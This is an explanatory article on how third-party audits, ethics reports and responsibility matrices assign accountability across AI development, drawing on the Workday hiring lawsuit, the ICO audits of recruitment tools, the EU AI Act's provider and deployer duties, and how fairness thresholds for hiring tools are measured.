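# Third-Party Audits and Ethics Reports as Ways of Assigning Responsibility in AI Development

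## What audits and ethics reports are, and why responsibility for AI gets lost

In a third-party audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, a body that did not build the system and does not sell or use it checks the system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. An ethics report is a structured document in which a party states what it did about ethical risks, such as discrimination or loss of privacy, while developing or using the system. Regulators, researchers and companies have taken an interest in both, partly because an AI system usually passes through several organisations before it affects anyone, which can make it hard to say which of them is responsible when it causes harm.

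A lawsuit over hiring software is a well-documented example. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform of Workday, a human-resources software company, and that every employer turned him down. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. He sued Workday for discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday argued that the federal statutes did not cover it because it was a software vendor. In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. She let further claims proceed in June 2026, as Sellers reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026).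 Workday denies wrongdoing, and neither ruling settles whether its software discriminated.

Suppose, though, that such a tool did reject a qualified applicant because of race or disability. The firm that supplied the training data can say that it sold records of past hiring and had no part in what anyone built from them. The developer of the underlying model can say that it never knew a customer would use it to rank job applicants. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) says that developers in general know their models' limitations but not how others will use them.

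The software vendor can say that hiring is the employer's business. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, audited providers of recruitment tools in 2023 and 2024. Its *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) records that some providers had tried to pass all responsibility for compliance to recruiters, usually under vague contracts. The employer can also deny responsibility by saying that it bought a finished product and that its staff only consulted the score. The ICO's *Key findings* on automated recruitment warns that some employers may class a tool as decision support when it is actually making the decision.

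Each of these answers may be partly true, which makes them hard to rebut. Lin raised the difficulty with Workday's lawyers through a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know. Workday's counsel accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer could succeed only if the employer knew what was happening. Lin wrote that if the vendor also fell outside the statutes, it appeared that nobody would be liable.

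### The stages of an AI system's life

Dividing a system's life into development stages helps show where responsibility gets lost. A provider builds a model or system, or puts it on the market under its own name, so the model developer and the software vendor are both providers. A deployer uses the system in its own work, as an employer does when it screens applicants.

| Stage | What happens | Parties usually at work |
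|---|---|---|
| Design | Someone decides what the system is for and what counts as success | Provider, sometimes with a deployer that commissions the system |
| Data | People collect, clean and label the examples the model will learn from | Data suppliers, labelling contractors, provider |
| Training | Engineers fit the model to the data | Model developer |
| Testing | Testers measure accuracy, bias and failures | Model developer, vendor, sometimes outside testers |
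| Release | The provider puts the model or product on the market, with instructions and contract terms | Model developer, vendor |
| Integration | Technicians connect the system to other software and set its thresholds | Vendor, contractors, deployer |
| Use and monitoring | The system processes real cases while staff watch for errors and complaints | Deployer, vendor |
| Retirement | The parties withdraw the system and decide what to keep | Deployer, vendor |

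The EU's AI Act gives "provider" and "deployer" roughly the meanings used here, but Reed and colleagues reserve "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts a model and call the employer the "user". Anyone comparing a contract with a research paper should check what the terms mean in each.

Later stages can also feed back into earlier ones. A vendor may use the applications it processes for one employer to train a central model, which it then supplies to all its customers. According to the ICO, this makes the vendor a controller of the data (the organisation that decides why and how to process it), with fuller legal duties than a processor, which acts on someone else's instructions. Several of the providers the ICO audited had wrongly described themselves as processors.

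Knowledge can be lost at each handoff, when data, a model or a system passes from one party to the next. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the firm at the end of the chain may not know what risks it has taken on. Suppliers may withhold information, most likely for commercial reasons. A supplier may not know that it has created a risk. Or the risk may arise only when components from different suppliers interact, so that nobody sees it until the system is in use.

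### Four senses of "responsible"

The word "responsibility" adds to the confusion because it can mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that moral responsibility overlaps with causality, role, accountability and liability, and people in a dispute over an AI system can switch between these without noticing. A party may have caused the harm, by acting or by failing to act. It may have had a duty, which is a task assigned by law, contract or role, such as testing the tool for bias. It may be accountable, meaning it must explain its conduct to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Or it may be liable, meaning the law requires it to pay or to suffer a penalty.

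One party can be responsible in one of these senses and not in the others. In 2026, Lin let stand a claim that Workday's software treats gaps in employment history as a sign of disability. If that were true of some tool, the engineer who chose to feed it employment gaps would have helped cause the rejections, but the rejected applicants would be unlikely to get damages from the engineer. An employer's purchasing manager might have had a duty to ask for the bias tests and never asked. The employer might be liable for software it did not write. A lawyer whom Sellers quotes says that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, has made it very clear that employers answer for their vendors' mistakes. If an auditor calls a party "responsible" without saying in which sense, that party can easily dispute the finding.

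### Too many hands, or no hand in control

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to assign moral responsibility to any one of them. Thompson (1980) argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* that the two usual responses, blaming the person at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole, both distort the idea of responsibility. Thompson (2014) wrote in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that a leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers little for it, and that the gesture often ends the search for anyone else responsible. Blaming only the organisation makes its members all equally guilty or all excused, whatever each of them did.

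Thompson's first remedy is to describe the failure more narrowly. Nobody in particular causes "the environmental harm from a massive oil spill", but particular people do fail to take the usual safety precautions on a well. Similarly, when an AI system discriminates, nobody is obviously responsible for the discrimination, but someone may well be responsible for not comparing rejection rates by race before release. Thompson admits that this remedy is limited, since the harm often exceeds the sum of the individuals' faults. He therefore proposes naming overseers in advance to watch and correct the structure, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail. Responsibility matrices, which are tables showing each party's responsibility for each task, apply much the same idea to AI projects.

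The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996, listing it as one of four barriers to accountability. The other three were treating software bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits her argument for machine learning. The classic case of many hands is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causes included software errors, poor testing, exaggerated claims of reliability, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports. Any one of these might have done no lasting damage on its own.

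Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines can do harm even when nobody has made a mistake, unlike in many-hands cases, where some people have. He starts from the premise that we can justly hold people responsible only for what they control. An ordinary machine's operating manual specifies what the machine will do, and so transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. The operator is then responsible for the results unless the machine departs from its specification, in which case the manufacturer is. This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning in use. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that strands an executive for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own program to suit the building's traffic, and that no one could have predicted what it would do that day. Matthias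 concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or live with harms for which nobody can justly be blamed.

It is doubtful how far this argument applies to hiring. Matthias makes a large concession in a footnote, where he says the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning of the dangers. This shifts the question of responsibility from the single bad outcome to earlier choices about testing, release and warnings, over which people had ordinary control. The argument is also weaker for a screening model that stays fixed after release than for the lift, because the developer could have tested the same model that was later used on applicants. It fits AI agents better, since they choose their own means to a goal. Reed and colleagues think that rules based on human foresight and control may become increasingly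 unworkable for such agents.

Courts can assign liability without settling the philosophical questions about responsibility. The US District Court for the Northern District of California focused on the function that employers had allegedly delegated, which was rejecting and advancing candidates. In the court's view, it made no difference under the statutes whether a person or a program performed that function.

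### Accountability needs a forum

Accountability is the one of the four senses that bears most directly on audits and reports. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The obligation can be informal, and Bovens counts voluntary audits as a case where it is self-imposed.

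He insists that consequences must at least be possible. Otherwise, in his view, an actor is only handing over information. The consequences need not be fines, since bad publicity can end a career, and they need not come from the forum that asked the questions. Many public audit offices, for example, can expose waste but cannot order anyone to stop it, so parliament puts pressure on the minister. Likewise, an AI auditor can ask questions and reach a judgement, but the consequences usually have to come from a regulator, a court or a large customer.

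Openness alone does not meet this standard, because publishing something does not oblige anyone in particular to scrutinise it. Workday, for example, says that it rigorously tests its products under a "Responsible AI program". That statement becomes part of an accountability relationship, as Bovens defines it, only once some forum can examine the tests and act on what it finds.

### Audits, their neighbours and ethics reports

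*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of compliance with standards fixed in advance. The auditor works from criteria, which are requirements precise enough to tell whether someone has met them. The auditor's findings state whether each criterion was met and on what evidence.

Audits are usually classified by the auditor's relation to the organisation under review. In a first-party or internal audit, the organisation's own staff do the checking, though not the staff who did the work. In a second-party audit, a customer checks its supplier, as when an employer sends its own experts to check a vendor's bias tests. In a third-party audit, the auditor is independent of the organisation and its customers. Verma and colleagues consider internal audits useful because they can catch faults before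 release, but report that outsiders do not find them credible and rarely see the results. Third parties sometimes audit without being invited. For example, the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and Verma and colleagues count this investigation as an audit.

People often use the word "audit" loosely. An evaluation measures how a system behaves, for instance how often it misjudges CVs from different groups. It doesn't need a pass mark, but it becomes evidence in an audit when someone compares the result with a criterion. Assurance is the wider effort to give other people good grounds for confidence in a system. Goodman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, written for a US government agency, says assurance should let others assess whether a system lives up to the claims about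 it, meets baseline criteria for trustworthiness, or both. Certification is a formal statement, by a body with the standing to make it, that a system or organisation meets a standard. An audit may lead to a certificate, or only to a list of failures.

Unlike all of these, an ethics report is written by the party itself. It is also more specific than a statement of principles such as "We are committed to fairness," because it would state which team compared rejection rates across which groups, at what stage, and what the team changed afterwards. Some of this material already appears in model cards, system cards and datasheets, which are short standard descriptions of a model, a whole system or a dataset. An auditor can test what the report asserts. Goodman describes accountability as a chain in which disclosures support independent evaluations, which feed into consequences such as liability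 and regulation.

### Two claims

Supporters claim that audits and ethics reports assign responsibility, so that anyone can find out who had which duty at which stage. They also claim that these tools make ethical principles enforceable, so that a party that ignores fairness or privacy faces some consequence.

Audits and ethics reports can make it clear who is responsible for a failure without leading to any consequences. For example, a vendor's ethics report might name the manager who was to test for racial bias, and an outside auditor might find that the manager never ran the test. Even if nobody disputes the finding, the vendor can ignore it and keep selling unless a regulator, court or customer will act on it. The vendor may even advertise that it had an audit, which critics call audit washing.

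Real cases tend to be less stark. The ICO made 296 recommendations to the recruitment-tool providers that agreed to its audits. The providers accepted 97 per cent in full and the rest in part, and the regulator went back to some of them to check on serious outstanding risks. These audits did much more than produce a report, though a provider that accepts a recommendation has only promised to act on it.

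Enforcement can also happen when duties are not clearly assigned. A court could order a vendor to pay damages without ever learning which of the vendor's teams made the decision that caused the harm.

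## Dividing development into stages and naming who answers for each

Project managers have long used responsibility matrices, usually in a form called RACI (responsible, accountable, consulted and informed). The "accountable" person answers for a task and the "responsible" person does the work. The matrix below uses "does" instead of "responsible" because "responsible" already has too many meanings in disputes over AI.

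### How to build a responsibility matrix

Whoever draws up the matrix first lists the tasks that someone has to do at each stage, from design to retirement. Each task should be small enough that an outsider could later find out whether anyone did it. "Ensure fairness" is too broad, but "Before release, compare the shares of men and women whom the tool passes" is about right, because an outsider can check for a dated result.

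The matrix should then name one accountable party for each task. If two companies both answer for a test, each can assume that the other has run it. When tasks are divided between companies, naming the company may be enough. Inside a company, the matrix should name a post, such as the head of product, because someone has to answer the questions. That person doesn't have to do the work, but does need the power to order it, pay for it and delay the release if the result is bad. Without that power, a junior analyst who answers for bias testing can only take the blame.

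The remaining cells show who does the task, whom they must consult and whom they must inform. The team consults people while they can still object to a decision, and informs others afterwards, usually because their work depends on the result. A team can easily list the staff who will use a tool as people to inform when it should consult them.

The last step is to read the finished table across its rows and down its columns. If a row has no accountable party, someone can neglect that task without consequence, while a row with two is likely to cause a dispute over who is responsible. A column may show that a company answers for something it has no information about or no power to change.

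### A résumé-screening tool

Suppose a vendor builds a résumé-screening tool on a language model it rents from another company, and an employer uses the tool to score applicants. The table shows how each of the three companies might describe its own role before any negotiation. A means the company answers for the task, D means it does the work, C means it expects to be consulted, and I means it expects to be informed.

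| Stage | Task | Model developer | Vendor | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Decide which jobs and decisions the tool is fit for | | A, D | C |
| Data | Check the language model's training text for bias | A, D | I | |
| Data | Check the past hiring records that will tune the tool | | A, D | C |
| Training | Adapt the language model to score résumés | C | A, D | |
| Testing | Compare scores across groups on sample résumés | | A, D | I |
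| Testing | Compare pass rates among this employer's own applicants | | C | I |
| Release | Write instructions and list known failures | C | A, D | I |
| Integration | Set the score below which nobody reads an application | | A, D | A |
| Use and monitoring | Read a sample of the rejected applications | | I | A, D |
| Use and monitoring | Retest the tool when the language model changes | | I | I |
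| Retirement | Delete the applicants' data | | A, D | A |

Two rows have no owner. Nobody compares pass rates by race and sex among the employer's own applicants, which would show whether the tool puts real people at a disadvantage. The vendor has tested the tool on sample résumés and doesn't know the race or sex of the real applicants, while the employer thinks it has bought a tested product. Nobody retests the tool when the language model changes. The model developer updates its model for thousands of customers and may know nothing about résumé screening. The vendor expects someone to tell it if anything important has changed, and the employer may not know which model the tool uses.

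Two other rows, the cut-off score and deletion, each have two owners. The vendor ships the tool with a default cut-off score, which the employer is free to change but never does. If the cut-off excludes good candidates, each can blame the other. Splitting the task usually solves this. The vendor answers for the default and the evidence behind it, and the employer answers for using that score for a particular vacancy. Deletion splits in the same way, because a vendor that keeps applications to train its central model holds them for its own purposes as well as the employer's.

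The rows without an owner are harder to fix, because somebody has to take on a burden. The employer is the natural owner of the pass-rate comparison, since it has the applicants and makes the decision, but it needs the vendor to hand over scores in a form it can analyse. The vendor should own the retest, but it can do so only if it knows when the model changes. The matrix therefore needs another row, "Give notice of model changes", for which the model developer answers. Much of the value of drawing up a matrix comes from finding rows like this one.

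Some gaps may benefit the people who leave them. Reed and colleagues point out that a company that monitors its AI closely produces evidence that regulators can use against it, while one that monitors little can plausibly claim ignorance. They also cite a review by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, of the first year of risk assessments required by the country's online safety law. It found that many online services had not clearly identified who was responsible for the assessment process.

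### Three lines of defence inside a company

Writing "vendor" in a cell identifies the company that answers for a task, but not the person or team within it. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett proposes that AI companies borrow a model from banking and other industries. The first line is the managers and teams who build and run the product and are responsible for the risks it creates. The second line is made up of specialists in risk, compliance or ethics, who advise the first line, set rules for it and challenge its judgements. The third line is internal audit, whose staff check the work of the other two and report to the board of directors, so that executives can't simply suppress findings about their own work.

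At the résumé vendor, the engineers would compare scores across groups and the head of product would answer for the result. A compliance officer would decide which groups the comparison must cover and how large a gap is acceptable. An internal auditor would check whether the engineers had run the test as the compliance officer specified and whether the specification was any good. An outside auditor is not part of any of the three lines and can rely on their work only after checking it.

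Schuett argues that the arrangement would help companies find risks that no team covers, manage risks better and give boards a clearer view of what management is doing. The argument is plausible, but it rests on reasoning and on practice elsewhere, not on measurements from AI companies. A small vendor may also have no internal auditor, so the head of product may end up reviewing her own work.

British financial regulation goes further by making individuals answer to the regulator. Under its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, Reed and colleagues explain, the staff it covers are personally responsible for achieving the outcomes the regulator requires and can face penalties. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, has not yet settled how this applies when an AI system acts autonomously. People named in an ordinary company's matrix face no comparable consequences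 unless the company itself imposes them.

### An outside assessment organised around a matrix

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, built an assessment procedure around a responsibility matrix and tried it on two real systems. They prefer "assurance" to "audit" because they want to help a team improve while it works, and they associate audits with finding fault afterwards. Their procedure still relies on written criteria and ends in a grade, so in practice the difference is partly one of tone.

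They set themselves five design requirements. The procedure should:

- examine both how people built the system and how it turned out;
- cover every stage and everyone involved, including the people the system affects;
- give the assessor clear instructions;
- produce concrete recommendations; and
- come with evidence that it is usable and effective.

The last requirement is not routinely met. An earlier review by some of the same researchers found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI lacked even suggestive evidence of either.

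The procedure has four components. A responsibility matrix shows how involved six groups (leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities) are at each stage of the work. An interview protocol lists questions for each group, with more questions where the matrix shows more involvement. A maturity matrix describes four levels of practice, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and the assessor uses it to rate the process and the outcome separately under each heading. For example, a team rates as lagging on whether a tool fits the organisation if it never considered how people do the job today. Finally, a report template includes an overall grade, chosen from four. The lowest grade means that the assessor did not get enough access to judge.

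Kim and colleagues leave the cells of their responsibility matrix blank because, they say, levels of responsibility may differ from one system to the next. That is sensible, but it means they haven't tested the hardest part, which is getting people to agree on who answers for what. The matrix records levels of involvement and doesn't require the parties to name a single owner. The framework's terms are also easy to misread. A "deployer" is someone who pilots the system and connects it to existing software, while the person who uses its output at work is an "end-user".

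#### The trials

The first trial covered a large private firm's tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already retired. The researchers interviewed four employees. The second covered a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which the agency was still testing. They interviewed seven people there, including three end-users. They also gave six practitioners in auditing, assurance or governance a ten-minute presentation of the framework and asked what they thought.

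The interviews revealed problems. The document-tagging project began because business leaders were keen to show they were doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the project was technically feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users at the start, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The tool was poorly received in testing, and the firm never used it. At the housing agency, an end-user wanted to know how the model affected people later on but had no way to find out.

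Both trials also showed that the names in a matrix quickly go out of date. Three successive teams had worked on the housing model, and one person interviewed about the tagging tool had joined after the early decisions were made. Several people held two or three roles at once, and the stages overlapped or repeated. A matrix therefore needs dates and a record of who took over from whom. Without them, an auditor who arrives two years later may find only the name of someone who has left.

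The trials are weak evidence that the framework works. The researchers used interviews about the first system to design the maturity matrix, then applied it to that same system. They did not collect data, performance records or documentation from either system, so they mainly tested the half of the framework that covers process. They interviewed nobody from the affected communities and did not check later whether either organisation had improved. Kim and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call their evidence exploratory. PricewaterhouseCoopers, which sells assurance services, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the research.

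Most of the six practitioners found the framework clear and comprehensive, but one, a lawyer at a large car company, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. Three said the framework would need changes for companies that build on somebody else's model, such as a new role for "integrators". The six groups in the matrix have no obvious place for an outside supplier, so the model developer in the résumé example would not appear in it.

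### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU's AI Act assigns duties to companies rather than to particular jobs. Hiring tools fall within its "high-risk" category, which carries the heaviest duties. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers providers that sell into the EU wherever they are based, including vendors in California.

| Role | In the résumé example | Main duties |
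|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | The vendor | Meet the Act's technical requirements, run a quality management system, keep documentation, pass a conformity assessment before sale, correct faults |
| Deployer | The employer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, tell workers and applicants about it |
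| Importer | An EU firm that brings in a foreign vendor's tool | Check that the provider has done the assessment and the paperwork, and hold back a tool that appears not to comply |
| Distributor | A reseller | Check the markings and instructions, and hold back a tool that appears not to comply |
| Provider of a general-purpose model | The language-model company | Document the model and tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do; for the most powerful models, also assess and reduce large-scale risks |

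Shoosmiths' *EU AI Act defining key roles in the value chain* notes that an organisation that modifies an AI system and then uses it may be both provider and deployer.

#### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer, importer, distributor or anyone else takes on the full duties of a provider by putting their own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifying such a system in a way that leaves it high-risk, or changing the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk. In the first case, the parties can agree by contract to divide the duties differently.

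The third route is probably the easiest to take by accident. An employer that buys a general chatbot for its office staff is not using a high-risk system. If its recruiters then use the chatbot to rank applicants, the employer has arguably changed its purpose and become the provider of a high-risk hiring tool, with the testing and documentation duties of that role. The second route is less clear. Changing the cut-off score within a range the vendor planned for would probably not be a substantial modification, but retraining the tool on the employer's own hiring records might be.

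A similar question arises when a vendor retrains the language model itself. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act does not specify who must then comply. Under the European Commission's working rule, the vendor becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few résumé vendors will use nearly that much.

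#### The text now in force

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed paragraphs 2 and 4 of Article 25 from 27 July 2026, so older copies of the Act have the wrong wording for both. When a new company becomes the provider, the original one ceases to be the provider of that specific system, but it must now give its successor enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide targeted access for testing. Under paragraph 4, the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts, now expressly including suppliers of AI models, must set out in a written agreement what information, access and help the provider will get. Breaches of either paragraph can now bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

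Under a large exception in paragraph 2, the original provider owes its successor no such help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to become a high-risk one. The maker of the office chatbot could put that in its terms, and an employer whose recruiters ignored it would then have a provider's duties but lack a provider's knowledge of the system. Paragraph 4 might still require the two to make a written agreement, though how the provisions fit together is unclear. That paragraph's exemption for open-source suppliers does not cover general-purpose models, yet it is hard to see how a vendor that downloads a free one from the internet would get its maker to sign anything.

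Who has these duties also depends on the timetable. The duties of companies that make general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Those for hiring tools, including Article 25, were due to apply in August 2026, but the July regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027. A tool already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the vendor may keep selling the same design. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. For some years, two employers could therefore use similar screening software and only one of them would have these duties.

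#### What the Act leaves unassigned

The Act fills some gaps in the résumé matrix. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the current articles, which require the employer to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If the employer has reason to think that using the tool as instructed poses a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must also suspend use of the tool and tell the vendor and the authorities.

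No one may be legally responsible for the missing comparison of pass rates. Employers must monitor the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use", so their duty to make the comparison depends largely on whether the vendor's instructions ask for it. The 2026 amendment allows deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when that is strictly necessary to detect bias, but does not oblige them to look for it. The vendor must monitor its product after sale, using data that employers may or may not provide. An ordinary private employer is also exempt from the assessment of effects on fundamental rights that the Act requires of public bodies and some others. The row can therefore remain empty unless the vendor and the employer agree to fill it.

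### Do supply chains defeat the table?

A matrix works only if people can separate the tasks and hand them out. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that several companies often produce each result together, through data that keeps flowing between them. The résumé tool may send every application to the model developer's servers and wait for a reply, so the developer takes part in every rejection without knowing it. The paper also describes an "accountability horizon", meaning that a company can usually see its own suppliers and customers but not the companies beyond them. Nobody in the chain can then draw up the whole matrix or check it.

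Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, studied the same difficulty from the engineers' side. They interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Many did not think that the questions in ethics guidelines were theirs to answer, or that they had the power to act on them. They saw themselves as making one component, and thought the ethical questions belonged to whoever had supplied the previous part or would use the next one. So few interviews can't show how common this attitude is, but a badly drawn matrix would encourage it, because an engineer whose cell is blank could cite the matrix as evidence that the problem belongs to someone else.

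These are strong objections to using one table to settle responsibility for a whole supply chain, but they are weaker against a table that covers only one company's part. Each company can still list its own tasks and add rows for each handoff it takes part in, showing who must pass on which information and who must check it on arrival. Widder and Nafus themselves suggest that people should answer for what they can see and affect from their own position, including their dealings with the people next to them in the chain. Reed and colleagues would keep the company that uses the AI primarily responsible to regulators, but would also hold suppliers to account according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

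### Contracts and information duties

A contract is the obvious way to fill in a handoff row. The résumé vendor could require the model developer to give thirty days' notice of changes and keep the old version available in the meantime. The employer could require the vendor to share its test results, supply scores for the pass-rate comparison, and give an auditor access. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the vendor and the model developer, and the EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for it.

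Reed and colleagues doubt how much contracts can do, partly because suppliers keep commercial secrets. A buyer also has to know what to ask for, and the seller has to understand why the buyer needs it. An employer that has never heard of the underlying language model is unlikely to ask for notice of changes to it. Buyers may also lack bargaining power. Belo, a financial technology start-up in Argentina, suddenly lost access to Anthropic's model Claude, which disrupted service for more than 60 accounts. According to Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Belo could appeal only through a Google Form.

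A legal duty to disclose doesn't depend on the buyer's bargaining power, but the information disclosed tends to be general. Reed and colleagues say that a model developer has to document known biases in its training data, but probably can't predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London. A developer might warn that its model handles some dialects of English badly, but not know how this affects the ranking of applications for nursing jobs. Only the vendor or the employer can find that out, by testing. Reed and colleagues suggest that regulators could publish guidance on what information users should obtain from their suppliers, which would at least help buyers who don't know what to ask.

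### Audits at the handoffs

An audit can test whether the parts of a system work together, instead of relying on what each company says about its own part. Davis and colleagues take their model from aviation, where such checks are mandatory. They begin with the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had changed how the control software fitted into the aircraft without adequate review, and pilots lacked training to counter the resulting errors. Aviation certification, as they describe it, requires an independent auditor, a recognised standard, and tests of the whole system wherever the fault could lie there. The crashes happened despite these requirements, so certification does not guarantee safety, but such accidents are rare in aviation.

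They then searched for AI audits that look at integration in this sense. From 4,259 documents they selected 58, published between 2019 and 2024, and sorted the places where faults can arise into three groups: between components of one system, between a system and its surroundings, and between one company's system and another's. In the résumé example, an auditor could check the first by testing whether the software that reads uploaded files drops part of a CV before it reaches the model. For the second, the auditor could watch recruiters at work to see whether they treat a low score as a rejection, although the vendor meant it as advice. For the third, the auditor could compare the tool's scores before and after the model developer's latest update to catch faults passed on from the developer's system.

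Judging by who takes part in the audits reviewed, audits appear to cross company boundaries rarely. Developers of the audited system have a significant role in 46.6 per cent of the documents, domain experts in 44.8 per cent and end-users in 39.7 per cent. Outside vendors appear in only 25.9 per cent, where they help supply evidence but do not lead. Managers, who could order changes, appear in 10.3 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the audits use an internal approach, which Davis and colleagues attribute partly to outsiders' lack of access to the data and models. Model providers and the companies that build on their models rarely worked together to trace a system from end to end.

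Responsibility for the audits themselves is often unclear. Almost two-thirds of the documents describe joint audits, with three different auditor roles on average, and they often do not say who leads the audit or answers for its conclusions. Only 6.9 per cent examine whether anyone has clear authority over decisions where parts meet. An audit plan therefore needs its own responsibility matrix, with a single named person who signs the findings.

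These percentages describe the research literature more than auditing practice. About two-thirds of the documents propose a method rather than apply an existing one, and the searches, which ended in November 2024, favoured academic work. Fewer than 30 per cent deal with general-purpose or generative AI, and 12.1 per cent concern hiring. The review shows that methods for auditing handoffs exist and have had little use so far, but it can't show whether they prevent harm.

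An auditor who can't inspect a supplier's work can still assess the company's dependence on it, as one audit in the review did. Researchers who examined AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca found that outside partners had supplied some of the training data and models, and that this dependence limited what both the company and its auditors could check. An auditor of the résumé tool who can't inspect the language model could likewise record that the vendor is responsible for retesting a model it can't inspect.

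## Turning an ethical principle into something an auditor can check

A responsibility matrix can show that an employer is responsible for comparing men's and women's pass rates, but not how large a difference is acceptable. Ethical principles rarely settle that either, because people can agree on a principle without agreeing on what it requires. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed AI ethics guidelines published by companies, research institutions and public bodies. They found that the guidelines converged on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. But the guidelines differed on what those principles meant, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice.

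### From principle to evidence

To turn a principle into a criterion, somebody has to decide what the principle requires in this case, how to measure it, what result counts as a pass and what evidence will settle the question. For the résumé-screening tool, the steps might look like this.

| Step | Example | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Hiring should be fair | A legislature, or the company's board |
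| Requirement | The tool must not pass women much less often than men without a reason connected with the job | A legislature or regulator; otherwise the company's compliance staff |
| Measure | Women's pass rate divided by men's | A regulator or standards body; otherwise the company and its auditor |
| Threshold | At least 0.80 | A regulator; otherwise the company, or a customer through its contract |
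| Evidence | The employer's log of all applications in the past six months, from which the auditor recalculates the rates | The auditor, as far as the law or the contract gives access |

Different people may make the decisions that turn a principle into a checkable requirement, and sometimes nobody makes one of them. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, prescribes a measure but no threshold. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that each step needs its own justification, because wide agreement on a principle doesn't carry over to the requirements derived from it. For example, agreement that hiring should be fair doesn't justify choosing a threshold of 0.80 over 0.90.

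An audit report should state who chose the measure and the threshold, and why. If the company chose both, the auditor may only be confirming that it met a standard it already knew it could meet. The criterion also has to define its terms. "Pass" could mean that the tool recommended an applicant, that a recruiter interviewed them or that the employer hired them, and each definition would give a different figure.

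### Fairness in numbers

Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 120 of the men and 66 of the women. The men's selection rate is 120 ÷ 400, or 30 per cent, and the women's is 66 ÷ 300, or 22 per cent. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, so the women's is 22 ÷ 30, or 0.73.

The usual threshold, 0.80, comes from the "four-fifths rule" in US federal guidelines. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that federal agencies generally treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. The tool in the example selected six too few women to meet the threshold. Selecting 72 would have made their rate 24 per cent and the ratio exactly 0.80. The Equal Employment Opportunity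 Commission (EEOC) has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and a ratio below 0.80 does not prove unlawful discrimination, nor does a higher one rule it out.

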